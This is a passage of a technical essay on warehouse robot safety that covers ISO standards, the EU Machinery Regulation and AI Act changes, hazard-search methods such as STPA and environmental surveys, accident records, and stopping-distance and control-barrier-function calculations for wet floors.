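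ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, chiefly arms. Its scope assumes a workplace that is closed to the public and has working adults as operators. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition of the part on the robot itself, includes a table that matches its clauses to European legal requirements and lists mobility and explosion as "Not covered". The table does match a clause to the legal requirement on fire, but that requirement concerns fires that the machine itself might cause, not a fire that spreads to it from elsewhere.

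The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements, robot classes and rules for applications where people and robots work together. Its list of main changes doesn't mention machine learning. If an arm is mounted on a mobile base, another standard covers the base, and someone has to check the combination for hazards neither standard addresses, such as the arm shifting the robot's weight on a slippery floor when it reaches out.

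Robots that must actively balance, including two-legged and four-legged ones, have no ISO standard of their own for industrial use. According to the proposal for one, BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, these robots already work at industrial sites, but ISO 3691-4 excludes them and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. In June 2026 ISO listed the standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft open for consultation. The German standards body has had a project for the standard's European adoption since 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Robotics*.

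The draft allows for ground of varying height but excludes severe conditions, giving the same three examples as for trucks. It also excludes corrosive or potentially explosive environments. These limits could change before publication. If they remain, the standard will contain no requirements for some of the places where a legged robot's ability to step over debris would be most useful.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

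The law is broader than these standards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A company that builds robots for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer, so Amazon would have a manufacturer's duties even if it never sold its machines. BSI's table for ISO 10218 refers to the old directive, so once the regulation applies, a manufacturer relying on that standard will have to check whether the EU has cited it under the new law.

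Every manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment that begins by determining the limits of the machine, including its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". These limits are the closest legal equivalent of a design envelope. Misuse here means predictable human behaviour, such as a worker riding on a robot. A flood would fall under a different provision, which applies the detailed safety requirements when a hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw "or in foreseeable abnormal situations".

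The Regulation doesn't define a foreseeable abnormal situation. A burst sprinkler main in a building full of sprinklers probably qualifies, and designers whose records show they considered it and wrongly dismissed it would find it especially hard to argue otherwise. The cat litter paste is less clear, because nobody could be expected to predict that mixture, but a slippery aisle is easy to foresee. If an authority describes the hazard as loss of grip, the manufacturer should have dealt with it, whatever made the floor slippery.

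For autonomous mobile machinery, the European Union adds specific requirements, several of which correspond to rows in the assumption table:

- *Floor:* braking must ensure safety under all the ground, load and speed conditions "allowed for".
- *Network:* losing or regaining the connection must not create a hazardous situation, and protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.
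- *Obstacles and people:* the machine must move in an enclosed, protected zone, or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it.
- *Work area:* the instructions must specify the characteristics of the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. It must alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations present or impending" that require intervention. This is hard for a learned robot, because it can't raise an alert about something it fails to detect. Negri's baseline robot would probably not meet this requirement, since its operator receives only periodic logs and it can't recognise unfamiliar inputs.

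The Regulation also requires that a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded and the data kept for a year. The risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. The manufacturer must prevent learning from changing the machine's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation.

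Stricter checks apply when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as deciding whether to stop for a person. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), such systems are on a list of high-risk products that need a third-party conformity assessment. A robot that uses learning only to choose routes, and leaves protective stops to a conventional certified scanner, would not be in that category. The Regulation's definitions don't settle whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development but no longer changes. Many warehouse models may fit this description, so manufacturers should get an answer before they plan their assessment.

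For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer tested it. A completed assumption table would be a good start on describing the limitations.

### How the rules for AI in machinery changed in 2026

Until this summer, manufacturers expected learned safety functions in machinery to fall under the EU's AI Act as well. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly, on the grounds that applying both laws could lead to overlaps. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

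The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". This describes the plan fairly, but the Commission has yet to write the detailed rules. From January 2027 until the new rules apply, a learned safety function will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, including those on self-evolving behaviour, but not to the AI Act's fuller list of requirements.

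Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers that meet the AI Act's harmonised standards can benefit from a presumption of conformity with the corresponding machinery requirements. Negri's slides, which predate the change, match his proposed supervisor to the AI Act's articles on risk management, human oversight and robustness, among others. This comparison should remain useful because the Commission has to carry the same subjects over.

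### Can a narrow envelope make safety too easy?

A manufacturer can make almost any robot look safe by excluding the conditions it handles badly from the design envelope. The wording of the rules makes this possible, because brakes have to work on the ground conditions "allowed for", and the manufacturer decides which those are. A supplier could write "dry floors only", test on dry floors and report an excellent record, even if the customer's old sprinkler pipes could leak onto the floor.

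The law limits this tactic to some extent. An exclusion in the instructions doesn't make a burst pipe unforeseeable, and the general principles of safe design apply in all cases. If authorities find that a machine presents a risk even though it meets every requirement, European Union law obliges them to make the company remove the risk, or withdraw or recall the machine. But an authority has to notice the problem first, and that may not happen until someone is injured.

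A calculation shows what a narrow envelope can hide. The expected number of injuries a year is roughly

*N* = *H* × *r* + *E* × *q*,

where *H* is the robot-hours worked inside the envelope, *r* is the injury rate per hour there, *E* is the number of times a year that a robot finds itself outside the envelope, and *q* is the chance of an injury each time. The invented fleet works 730,000 robot-hours a year. Suppose that it injures someone once in 10 million hours on dry floors, that a leak floods an aisle four times a year, and that each leak catches ten robots. If each of those robots has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, then

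*N* = 0.073 + 0.4 = 0.473.

These rates are invented. In this example, the supplier's dry-floor record would cover only the 0.073, and about 85% of the expected injuries would come from a condition that the paperwork excludes. If the supplier narrowed the envelope further, *r* might improve while *E* rose.

The same calculation also supports a narrow envelope when the site handles departures from it well. If leak sensors and a tested fallback reduce *q* to 1 in 10,000, the second term falls to 0.004 and the total to 0.077, even though the supplier still hasn't claimed that the robots can work on wet floors. A wider envelope backed by a few hasty tests on wet concrete could easily be more dangerous, because the robots would then keep working in the water.

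A reviewer can therefore accept "dry floors only" if the site can detect water in time and the robots have a safe response to it. Without both, the exclusion is a disclaimer that does nothing to make a wet floor safer. The site must also maintain the leak sensors, because the supplier can't. If the entry under "owner" names a facilities manager who never agreed to maintain them, it is false.

A site can often estimate *E* from the records it already keeps of sprinkler trips, power cuts, network outages and cleaning. A supplier that excludes wet floors from the design envelope should ask for these records before it sells the robots. The records won't include conditions that nobody thought to record, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

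## Searching for changes that nobody has listed

A site's records don't cover unforeseen hazards such as wet cat litter, and a team that tries to list every hazard will mostly think of ones its members have seen before. Engineers can widen the search by surveying the robot's surroundings category by category, working out which conditions would make its ordinary commands dangerous, and reading accident reports from other sites, including sites with no robots.

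### Surveying the surroundings

Many hazard analyses start from the machine's design. A team combines each function with a fixed set of guidewords. SHARD, a set that the University of York developed for software, has six: omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. For the function "stop", "omission" means that the robot doesn't stop, and "late" means that it stops too late.

In 2011, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used these words on the design of a robot waiter. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, report that the words helped them find a wide range of internal errors, but not the things in a café that the robot might run into. The only features of the robot's surroundings that anyone mentioned were those involved in serving drinks. This made it hard to judge how serious an error was, because the harm from crossing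 the room too fast depends on whether the robot hits a chair or a child. One written assumption was that spills at the bar would not leak onto the main floor, which excluded a likely cause of a wet floor.

They then devised environmental survey hazard analysis, which starts from the surroundings. It targets what they call non-mission interactions, meaning encounters that have nothing to do with the robot's job and are infrequent but foreseeable. The analysts work through four steps:

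1. List what the site may contain under three headings: features of the environment (areas, surfaces, terrain and ambient conditions), obstacles and simple objects, and agents, which are things that move with a purpose, such as people, animals and other robots.
2. Sort the obstacles by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and sort the volumes by whether they are fixed, movable or already moving.
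3. For each item, write down how the robot would normally interact with it, how that could go wrong and what harm could follow.
4. Record measures that would reduce the risk, which then become safety requirements for the robot.

Sorting by shape covers every object, since every object has some shape, while a list of named objects can never be complete. In the invented warehouse, the team would see the word "surface" and ask what could cover the floor. Somebody would say water, and somebody who knows the stock might add cat litter, after which the paste would be easy to think of.

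The Bristol researchers first tried the method with outsiders at a workshop in September 2011. Four people spent less than two hours on the same robot waiter, and their worksheet included liquid or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall. Another group considered a search-and-rescue robot and listed burning rooms and vertical drops. They noted that the robot could cause harm by driving into a fire or by staying too far away to find it. The longest list came from a student's 2012 study of a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. It included fire sprinklers, detergent on the floor, spilt marbles and leaking gas, all of which could turn up in a warehouse.

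These trials are encouraging but weak evidence. The inventors ran them and had to guide the participants, and no comparable group used another method at the same time. The workshop group might have thought of a wet floor anyway. The student brainstormed the list without surveying a care home, and the work on the rescue robot was difficult because none of the researchers knew enough about rescue operations. A warehouse team therefore needs people who work in the building, such as a night cleaner or whoever books in the goods.

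### When an ordinary command becomes unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the method in four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and then work out scenarios that could lead to those actions.

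According to Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a controller can go wrong in four ways. It can fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or end one too soon or apply it for too long. Each entry must also state a context, since "stop" is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody adds where the robot is and what is around it. When the sprinkler main bursts in the invented warehouse, the stop command could be unsafe in all four ways:

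- *Not given:* the laser scanner doesn't register a person who has slipped and is lying in the water, so the robot drives on.
- *Given:* the robot stops in the only dry aisle while people are leaving.
- *Given too late:* the robot brakes at a distance that was sufficient on dry concrete.
- *Ended too soon:* the brakes release once the wheels stop turning, although the robot is still sliding.

The last entry resembles an aircraft accident that Thomas (2018) uses as an example. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over the wet runway. The software used the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground. The wheel brakes took 4 seconds to engage and the reverse thrusters took 9, by which time the aircraft was more than halfway down the runway. Two people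 died. The software had worked as designed, but the water had reduced the grip and made the software's measurements misleading. A warehouse robot that estimates its movement from its wheels has the same weakness.

Negri applied STPA to the Amazon logistics robot and lists nine unsafe control actions, along with nine selected scenarios that could lead to them. Several of the scenarios would be hard to find by looking for broken parts. In one, staff wear yellow vests that don't match the training data. In another, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as a person enters the blind spot. In a third, someone has moved a stack of pallets, and the robot misjudges its own position by more than 0.2 metres. None of the nine scenarios involves a flood, a spill or smoke. One of his constraints requires the robot always to stay further from people than its braking distance,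 and a wet floor would violate it by lengthening that distance. The analysis can therefore include this hazard, but only if somebody thinks of water.

Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a user complaint about this gap, that identifying unsafe control actions works well but "the scenario process feels ad-hoc". He is developing a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find what is missing. Until that structure is established, an environmental survey is a good source of contexts, and analysts can use STPA to find which commands become dangerous in them. Combining methods is practical. For example, *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* describes a guideword analysis of the robot's operation alongside STPA for people's actions.

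Either analysis can go out of date. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) warns that the value of its analysis falls greatly if the built system differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it. Retraining a learned robot can create such a difference without any visible change, so the team should review its list of contexts again after each new model.

### Accidents at sites without robots

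Many warehouses have flooded, and ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, describes such events in enough detail to be useful. Few robots have been through a flood, so an analyst should search ARIA for conditions, such as water on a floor or loss of power, and leave out the word "robot". For each record, the analyst then asks what a robot would have encountered there.

One ARIA record closely resembles the burst main. A valve on the sprinkler network of a 22,000 m² warehouse froze and broke. The leak lowered the pressure, which started two diesel pumps, and they kept running after the backup water tank was empty. The engines relied on the pumped water for cooling, so one overheated and caught fire. Staff put the fire out quickly because the pump room held nothing else that could burn, but the sprinklers didn't work until they were repaired. One frozen valve had put water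 on the floor, started a fire and disabled the sprinklers. A team that listed "burst main" and "fire" as separate events could easily miss that combination.

According to the record, some storage areas were "slightly flooded" and the goods, which stood on pallets, suffered no loss. This was a minor leak in a building without robots, but with ten robots in the aisle, the slight flooding would have been the main danger to people. Accident databases tend to grade events by damage, injury and cost, so an analyst who reads only the records graded as severe will miss many of those that matter most for robots.

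The second record is of a much larger flood. After four days of heavy rain, two retention basins overflowed onto the site of a logistics warehouse and filled its sunken unloading docks with water. The site's electrical substation, which stood at a low point, also flooded, and this stopped the pumps meant to remove the water. Mains power was off for nearly three weeks, and three generators ran for 25 days. The telephone system kept working because its switch had a backup supply. According to ARIA, the operator reported 36 hours of downtime and more than 100 million euros in damage and lost business. The flood shows that the docks may be the first exit to become unusable when robots have to carry goods out of a flooding building.

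The third site, a car-parts plant, had only a few centimetres of water. The operator shut down the equipment, closed the plant to people and monitored the water level. According to ARIA, no outside body had issued a flood alert, and the staff found out about the flood when they saw the water rising. Waymo's cars in Atlanta had the same problem with warnings, so a site shouldn't count on a forecast arriving in time to clear its robots from the floor.

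Like a site's own records, accident databases leave out whatever nobody reported. They also rarely include the details a robot designer most needs, such as how slippery the floor was. Still, they contain combinations of events that people in a meeting are unlikely to think of, such as a frozen valve causing a pump fire.

### Grouping causes by what the robot loses

The list of causes soon gets too long to plan for one by one. Osborne and Hawkins advise monitoring the dangerous condition instead of the event that caused it, and this also works for organising the search. Whatever its cause, a sudden change makes a robot less safe by taking away one or more of a few things it needs to operate safely. The table applies this to the burst main, fuel leaking from a delivery truck and ice near a dock door.

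| What the robot loses | Burst main | Fuel spill | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | Film of water | Film of fuel | Frozen puddle |
| Sight | Spray on the lens, reflections | Sheen that looks like sealed concrete | Frost on the lens, fog |
| Position | Spinning wheels, markers under water | Spinning wheels, markers under fuel | Spinning wheels, markers under frost |
| Power | Water reaches a charger | Staff cut electricity to avoid sparks | Cold battery delivers less |
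| Communication | Water reaches a network cabinet | The power cut stops the wireless network | Cold disables an access point |
| A clear exit | Deep water or fallen cartons | Staff close off the area | Dock door freezes shut |
| The expected behaviour of people | They run, or enter robot lanes | They evacuate, or bring absorbent material | They walk slowly, or fall |

The entries are examples, and a real event may cause only some of these losses. The table lets the engineers write and test one response for each row. For example, a rule that no robot enters an aisle where another robot has lost grip works for all three causes and for the cat litter paste. Ice could form in the invented warehouse even though it isn't a cold store, because a building cold enough to freeze a sprinkler valve may also be cold enough to freeze the water that leaks out.

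Several losses usually occur together. Seven losses make 21 pairs, which a team can discuss one by one. For example, if the robots lose grip and communication at once, the fleet controller can't warn the robots behind that the floor ahead is slippery. For the loss of power and a clear exit, the team can ask whether people could push a robot without power out of a doorway. There are 35 groups of three, so a team would probably have to choose the most plausible ones.

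Grouping discards information about the cause, which the robot sometimes needs. Driving out slowly may be the best response to shallow water, but in a petrol spill the same manoeuvre could start a fire, because a spark from the robot could ignite the vapour. The grip row is correct for both liquids but incomplete for petrol, because it describes only how the spill affects the robot.

### When the danger is in the goods

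On 5 December 2018, a machine at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a 9-ounce (255 g) can of bear repellent, which contains concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers. Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, reported for ABC News that 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and that medical staff treated 30 more at the scene.

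Accounts of how it happened differ. The local authority's spokesman told ABC News that an official investigation had found that an automated machine punctured the can. *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital* (Morris, 2018), published on the day of the accident, reports that the can fell off a shelf and discharged. The Irish Times' *Amazon workers hospitalised after robot sets off bear repellent*, citing local media, reports that the can fell and a machine then punctured it. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* instead states that the robot was carrying the can, but gives no source. Better detection of small objects might have helped prevent the accident if the can was lying on the floor, but not if the robot was already carrying it.

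None of these accounts attributes the accident to a learned model, and none describes a sudden change that took away the robot's grip, sight, position, power or communication. People behaved differently only after the fumes had spread. Someone using the table of losses would therefore have had no reason to consider this accident. The table needs another row for what the robot could release, including the contents of the goods, chemicals from its own battery and a spark in petrol vapour.

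STPA could miss it as well. Negri's first loss is a worker injured or killed by the robot, which would cover the fumes. But the hazards he derives from that loss are that the robot touches or gets too close to a person, moves too fast near one, is in a restricted zone, or cannot move. A robot that punctures an aerosol can in an empty aisle creates none of these hazards. Because the omission occurs in the first step, analysts are unlikely to catch it in the other three, however carefully they work.

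EHS Today reports that a US standard for mobile robots now requires organisations that deploy them to carry out a risk assessment of the site, and argues that such an assessment would have caught the hazard. It may be right, but the questions it suggests are about floor conditions, overhead obstructions and narrow passageways, and none of them would prompt an assessor to consider what a can contains. Amazon's own records would have been a better source. Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018) cites public records of a 2015 accident in Haslet, Texas, in which a robot ran over a can of the same kind of product. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed an accident there but said she had no exact information about its root cause. Wired also found an accident in Indiana earlier in 2018, which a worker there attributed to a person dropping a can.

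The invented warehouse already checks whether new goods could be obstacles. Its goods-in supervisor should also ask what is inside each product and what would happen if a robot crushed it. The warehouse might then keep aerosols in a separate area or pack them in stronger boxes, neither of which requires the robot to recognise a can.

### How complete a search can be

*1.1 Identifying hazards*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, says that nobody can prove a team has identified every hazard, but that developers should still show sufficient confidence in their list. It says brainstorming and checklists are often enough when a robot takes over a well-understood task in a closed environment, while open environments need more guidance. A warehouse is fairly closed on an ordinary day but much less so during a flood, so a checklist that suits normal work may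 be inadequate for the conditions in this section.

Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol originally argued that their categories were logically complete, since everything is either background or an object and every object has a shape. Seven years later, in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) conceded that there was "no rigorous basis for asserting its completeness". They are trying to build one from formal ontologies, which are logically structured classifications of what exists. They still expect gaps when the abstract categories are applied to a real domain, because things can combine in too many ways to list. For example, a warehouse survey could list cat litter and water separately but miss the paste they form when mixed.

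There is a reasonable case against relying on such methods at all. Dogramadzi and colleagues themselves warn that a set of guidewords can look complete and mislead a manufacturer into believing its assessment is complete too. A thick worksheet may lead people to stop looking further, or lead a manager to conclude that the robot needs less protection. The surveys also take time, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tasks and sites.

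A structured search can find hazards that an earlier analysis missed. The first analysis of the robot waiter treated spilt drinks mainly as a result of the robot's mistakes, while the later survey recognised that the robot might have to drive on a wet floor. Harper and Caleb-Solly also give a legal reason for a structured search. They argue that, under the UK duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, a developer can't call a hazard unforeseeable if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified it. The duty doesn't require a complete list of hazards, but a developer that never surveyed the site would struggle to justify missing a wet floor.

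On balance, the search is worth doing, provided that nobody treats its result as proof of safety. Estimating how many surprises remain requires evidence from testing and operation, which a worksheet can't provide. The team should also write down where it stopped, so that a reviewer can challenge that decision. For instance, it might record that it considered each product spilling alone and with water, but not two products mixing.

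## Checking whether the robot has time to avoid harm

Even after the search has put a wet floor on the list, a robot that recognises water perfectly and always chooses the best available command can still hit somebody, because at some combinations of speed and distance every command ends in a collision. A sudden change in the floor can put a robot in that position even if it has made no mistake. Engineers can check for this in advance, starting with school-level mechanics.

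### Stopping distance on dry and wet floors

A robot moving at speed *v* covers some distance before it brakes and more while it brakes. If its reaction time *t* includes sensing, recognising and choosing, the first distance is *vt*. Braking at a constant deceleration *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the second distance is *v*²/2*a*. Together they give the stopping distance

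*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

The floor limits *a* to *eg*, where *g* is as before and *e*, the effective grip, is the friction coefficient times the share of the robot's weight on braked wheels.

The robots in the invented warehouse travel at 2 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an effective grip of 0.5, they stop in 0.60 + 0.41, or about 1.0 metre. If water cuts the grip to 0.1, they need 0.60 + 2.04, or about 2.6 metres. Suppose each robot has a protective zone extending 1.2 metres ahead, and anything the scanner detects there triggers a stop. On the dry floor, the robot stops with about 20 cm to spare. On the wet floor, it overruns the zone by 1.4 metres and is still moving at about 1.7 m/s when it reaches the far edge, where the person was standing.

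Faster computing wouldn't be enough, since a robot with no reaction time would still need 2.04 metres to stop. Swerving uses the same grip as braking, and it also needs room. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Specifications* (2025), the MiR250, a real robot with the same top speed, needs a corridor 1.45 metres wide, so it has no room to swerve in an aisle of about that width. The remaining option is to arrive more slowly. Setting *d* to 1.2 metres and solving for *v* gives a safe speed of about 1.27 m/s on the wet floor.

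The formula also shows that the earlier assumption table was wrong to allow 1 metre for braking alone. At the table's friction limit of 0.5, with half the weight on braked wheels, the effective grip is 0.25, and the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the reaction time. For it to stop inside the 1.2-metre zone, the floor's friction coefficient would have to be at least 0.68.

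### How slippery wet floors are

Published friction measurements for wet floors vary widely, and most come from research on shoes. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) instead drove a 40 kg robot with rubber tyres over five surfaces and measured the friction of each by dragging a sled across it. The friction coefficient was 0.39 for bare concrete and 0.15 (standard deviation 0.08) for concrete coated with a mixture of body wash and baby oil. The team didn't test plain water.

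*What Makes a Floor Slippery?* reports the friction between a rubber slider and six types of ceramic tile, both dry and wet. The tile with the highest friction coefficient when dry, 0.95, had the lowest when wet, 0.15. Another tile had a coefficient of 0.58 in both conditions. A dry test is therefore a poor guide to how slippery a floor will be after a pipe bursts.

The table applies these values to a robot at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

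| Surface | Friction coefficient | Stopping distance, all weight on braked wheels | Stopping distance, half the weight on braked wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare concrete | 0.39 | 1.1 m | 1.6 m |
| Concrete with soap and oil | 0.15 | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |
| Best wet tile | 0.58 | 1.0 m | 1.3 m |
| A middling wet tile | 0.28 | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |
| Worst wet tile | 0.15 | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |

Few warehouses have tiled floors. Ahmad, Tap and colleagues (2015) tested epoxy, which is closer to an industrial floor, along with porcelain and two ceramics in *Floor Slipperiness Measurement under Spillage Condition*. They swung a pendulum fitted with shoe material across each floor. The average reading fell from 56 on dry floors to 33 on wet ones and 22 with engine oil. Individual combinations of floor, shoe and liquid lost between 17% and 78% of their grip. If water reduced an effective grip of 0.5 by the average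 of about 42%, the robot would stop in 1.3 metres, only slightly beyond its zone.

The figure of 0.1 is pessimistic for plain water if every wheel brakes. If only half the weight is on braked wheels, 0.1 corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.2, which is within the measured range for wet and contaminated floors. The dry figure of 0.5 may be slightly high for concrete.

None of these tests used the polyurethane drive wheels of a robot like the MiR250. Mobile Industrial Robots specifies a "clean and dry" floor with a friction coefficient of 0.60 to 0.80, and Omron's *MD Series* specifies "No water, oil, or dirt", so a wet floor is outside the conditions both makers design for. A certificate from a flooring contractor may not help either. Safety Direct America's *Many Polished Concrete Floors are Slippery when Wet* reports that the results of two common test methods did not correlate on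 wet polished concrete. The company sells slip tests, but this finding reflects poorly on them. The site would do better to wet a closed-off stretch of its own floor, brake a fully loaded robot from top speed and measure how far it slides.

Ordinary driving won't reveal that a floor is too slippery for an emergency stop. An earlier edition of the specification, Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Specifications* (2024), limits the fully loaded robot's acceleration to 0.3 m/s², which requires an effective grip of only 0.03. If the robot also slows that gently in normal work, it could cross a wet aisle all day without a wheel slipping, then slide at its first emergency stop. Komarraju and colleagues had to command sudden reversals at full speed to make their robot's wheels slip.

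### The states that leave a way out

The stopping calculation is a simple case of a more general question, which is whether a robot in a given state has any sequence of commands left that avoids harm. The states for which the answer is yes form the viable set. For a robot driving straight at a stationary person, the state is the gap *s* and the speed *v*, and the viable set contains every state in which

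*s* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

A robot that is outside this set but has not yet made contact is in an inevitable collision state. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines this as a state that, once entered, will certainly lead to a collision within a specific time. The situation may still look safe to an observer, because a metre of empty floor may remain between the robot and the person.

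A robot moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.5 metres ahead of it is in the viable set on dry concrete, where it needs 1.0 metre to stop. When the water arrives, it needs 2.6 metres and is in an inevitable collision state. Its position, speed and software have not changed, but the boundary of the viable set has moved past it. The same happens at once to every robot on the wet part of the aisle that is moving at that speed with a gap between 1.0 and 2.6 metres.

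Other sudden changes move the boundary by changing other terms. A carton that lands 80 cm ahead reduces *s* so much that the robot can't stop in time, even on a dry floor. Smoke reduces the distance at which the robot can first detect a person. If the robot has to wait for a network message that never comes, *t* grows by the length of the wait. For each loss in the earlier table, engineers can estimate which term changes and by how much, and then check whether a robot at normal speed would still be in the set.

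People also move, so the robot's braking time matters as well as its braking distance. Passive safety requires the robot to have stopped before any collision occurs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves properties of this kind for robots with delays and bounded errors in their sensors and actuators. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop on the dry floor, so it must start reacting when the person is 2.1 metres away. On the wet floor it needs 2.3 seconds and must start reacting at 6.1 metres. Passive safety still permits the robot to stop somewhere dangerous, which is a problem when choosing a fallback.

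No short formula describes the viable set when there are several obstacles and the robot can steer and tip over. Engineers can compute the set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which assigns each state a number that is negative when a collision has become unavoidable. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that this takes too long to repeat for every new scene, and trains neural networks in advance to approximate the answer. Some of these networks start from the measured distance to the obstacle and learn only how much to subtract for the robot's dynamics. Such a network can't classify the inside of a known obstacle as safe, no matter how large its error. In the example here, the amount to subtract is the stopping distance, so a network that learned it from a model of a dry floor would subtract too little on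 a wet one.

### Filtering commands with a control barrier function

A robot can use the viable set while it drives. A control barrier function *h* measures the remaining safety margin, and is positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. A filter sits between the planner, which may be learned, and the motors. As *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes, the filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping the robot in the safe set. It will therefore correct dangerous commands even if the planner is unreliable.

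For the robot approaching a stationary person, a suitable function (leaving out the reaction time to keep the algebra short) is

*h* = *s* − *v*²/2*a*.

The filter requires the margin to shrink no faster than *kh* per second, where *k* is a constant that the engineer picks. As *h* gets smaller, the permitted rate gets smaller too, so the margin can approach zero but never cross it. If *u* is the commanded acceleration, the rate of change of *h* is −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*), and the requirement becomes

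*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

With *k* = 1 per second and the dry-floor value *a* = 4.9 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s can still accelerate a little when it is 3 metres from the person. At 1.5 metres, the filter calculates a margin of 1.1 metres and makes the robot brake at 2.2 m/s² or harder. When the margin reaches zero, the filter applies full braking, which is just enough to stop the robot in time on a dry floor.

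The guarantee depends on the brakes delivering the deceleration *a*, which they can't do on a wet floor. At an effective grip of 0.1, the robot can decelerate at only 0.98 m/s². Its true margin at 1.5 metres is about −0.5 metres, but the filter still calculates +1.1 metres. The robot hits the person at about 1 m/s, even though the filter works correctly according to its model.

The measured speed can also be wrong. On the soapy concrete, the body of Komarraju and colleagues' robot reversed direction about half a second after its wheels did, compared with a fifth of a second on bare concrete. A filter that takes *v* from the wheels would then overestimate its margin even further.

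*Braking within Barriers* (2025) explicitly treats friction as a limit on the braking force. Its example is a road vehicle with one side on a slippery surface, where braking as hard as possible on both sides would turn the vehicle. A warehouse robot with its left wheels in a puddle could swing into the shelving for the same reason. The method predicts what would happen under a prepared backup manoeuvre and uses this to choose a command that is both safe and achievable. The friction, or a lower bound on it, must still be known.

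Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, make the general point that such guarantees do not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed limits, and that restrictions must act before recovery becomes infeasible. One recent design could act too late. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, pair a learning controller with a conventional one that takes full control only once the robot has left a safety set. That works if the set has enough room around it for recovery. But its limits are fixed in advance, and if lost grip shrinks the viable set until it no longer contains the whole safety set, the conventional controller can take over when recovery is no longer possible. The design does shift gradually towards previously safe actions as the robot nears the limit, but it measures nearness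 to the same fixed limit.

### Slowing down always, or only on warning

An engineer has to choose which value of *a* the robot uses. Using the wet-floor value at all times limits robots at the invented site to 1.27 m/s, which leaves a permanent speed margin. Using the dry value until an alarm arrives lets them drive at 2 m/s on nearly every day of the year.

The permanent limit lengthens runs by less than the ratio of the speeds suggests, because loaded robots accelerate slowly. With the MiR250 speeding up and slowing down at 0.3 m/s², a 50-metre run takes 43.6 seconds instead of 31.7, or 38% longer. A 20-metre run takes 20% longer. If 50-metre runs make up half of each robot's working cycle, the site would need about 19 more robots to move the same goods. The extra robots would be expensive and would add traffic and robot-hours. The limit is also not low enough for every floor. At an effective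 grip of 0.05, a robot at 1.27 m/s needs 2.0 metres to stop.

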